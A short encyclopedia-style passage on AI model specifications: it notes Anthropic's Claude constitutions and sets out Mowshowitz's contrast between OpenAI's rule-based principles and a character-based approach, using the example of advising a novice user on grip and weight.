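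Anthropic published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023, according to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, and another document in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For a user with no settled preference, a rule could require an agent to mention grip and weight together, while a character-based approach would rely more on the model to notice that its first question might settle the user's preference. Outsiders can check a rule more easily, but whoever writes it has to foresee the situation and can't list every feature that a novice has never heard of.
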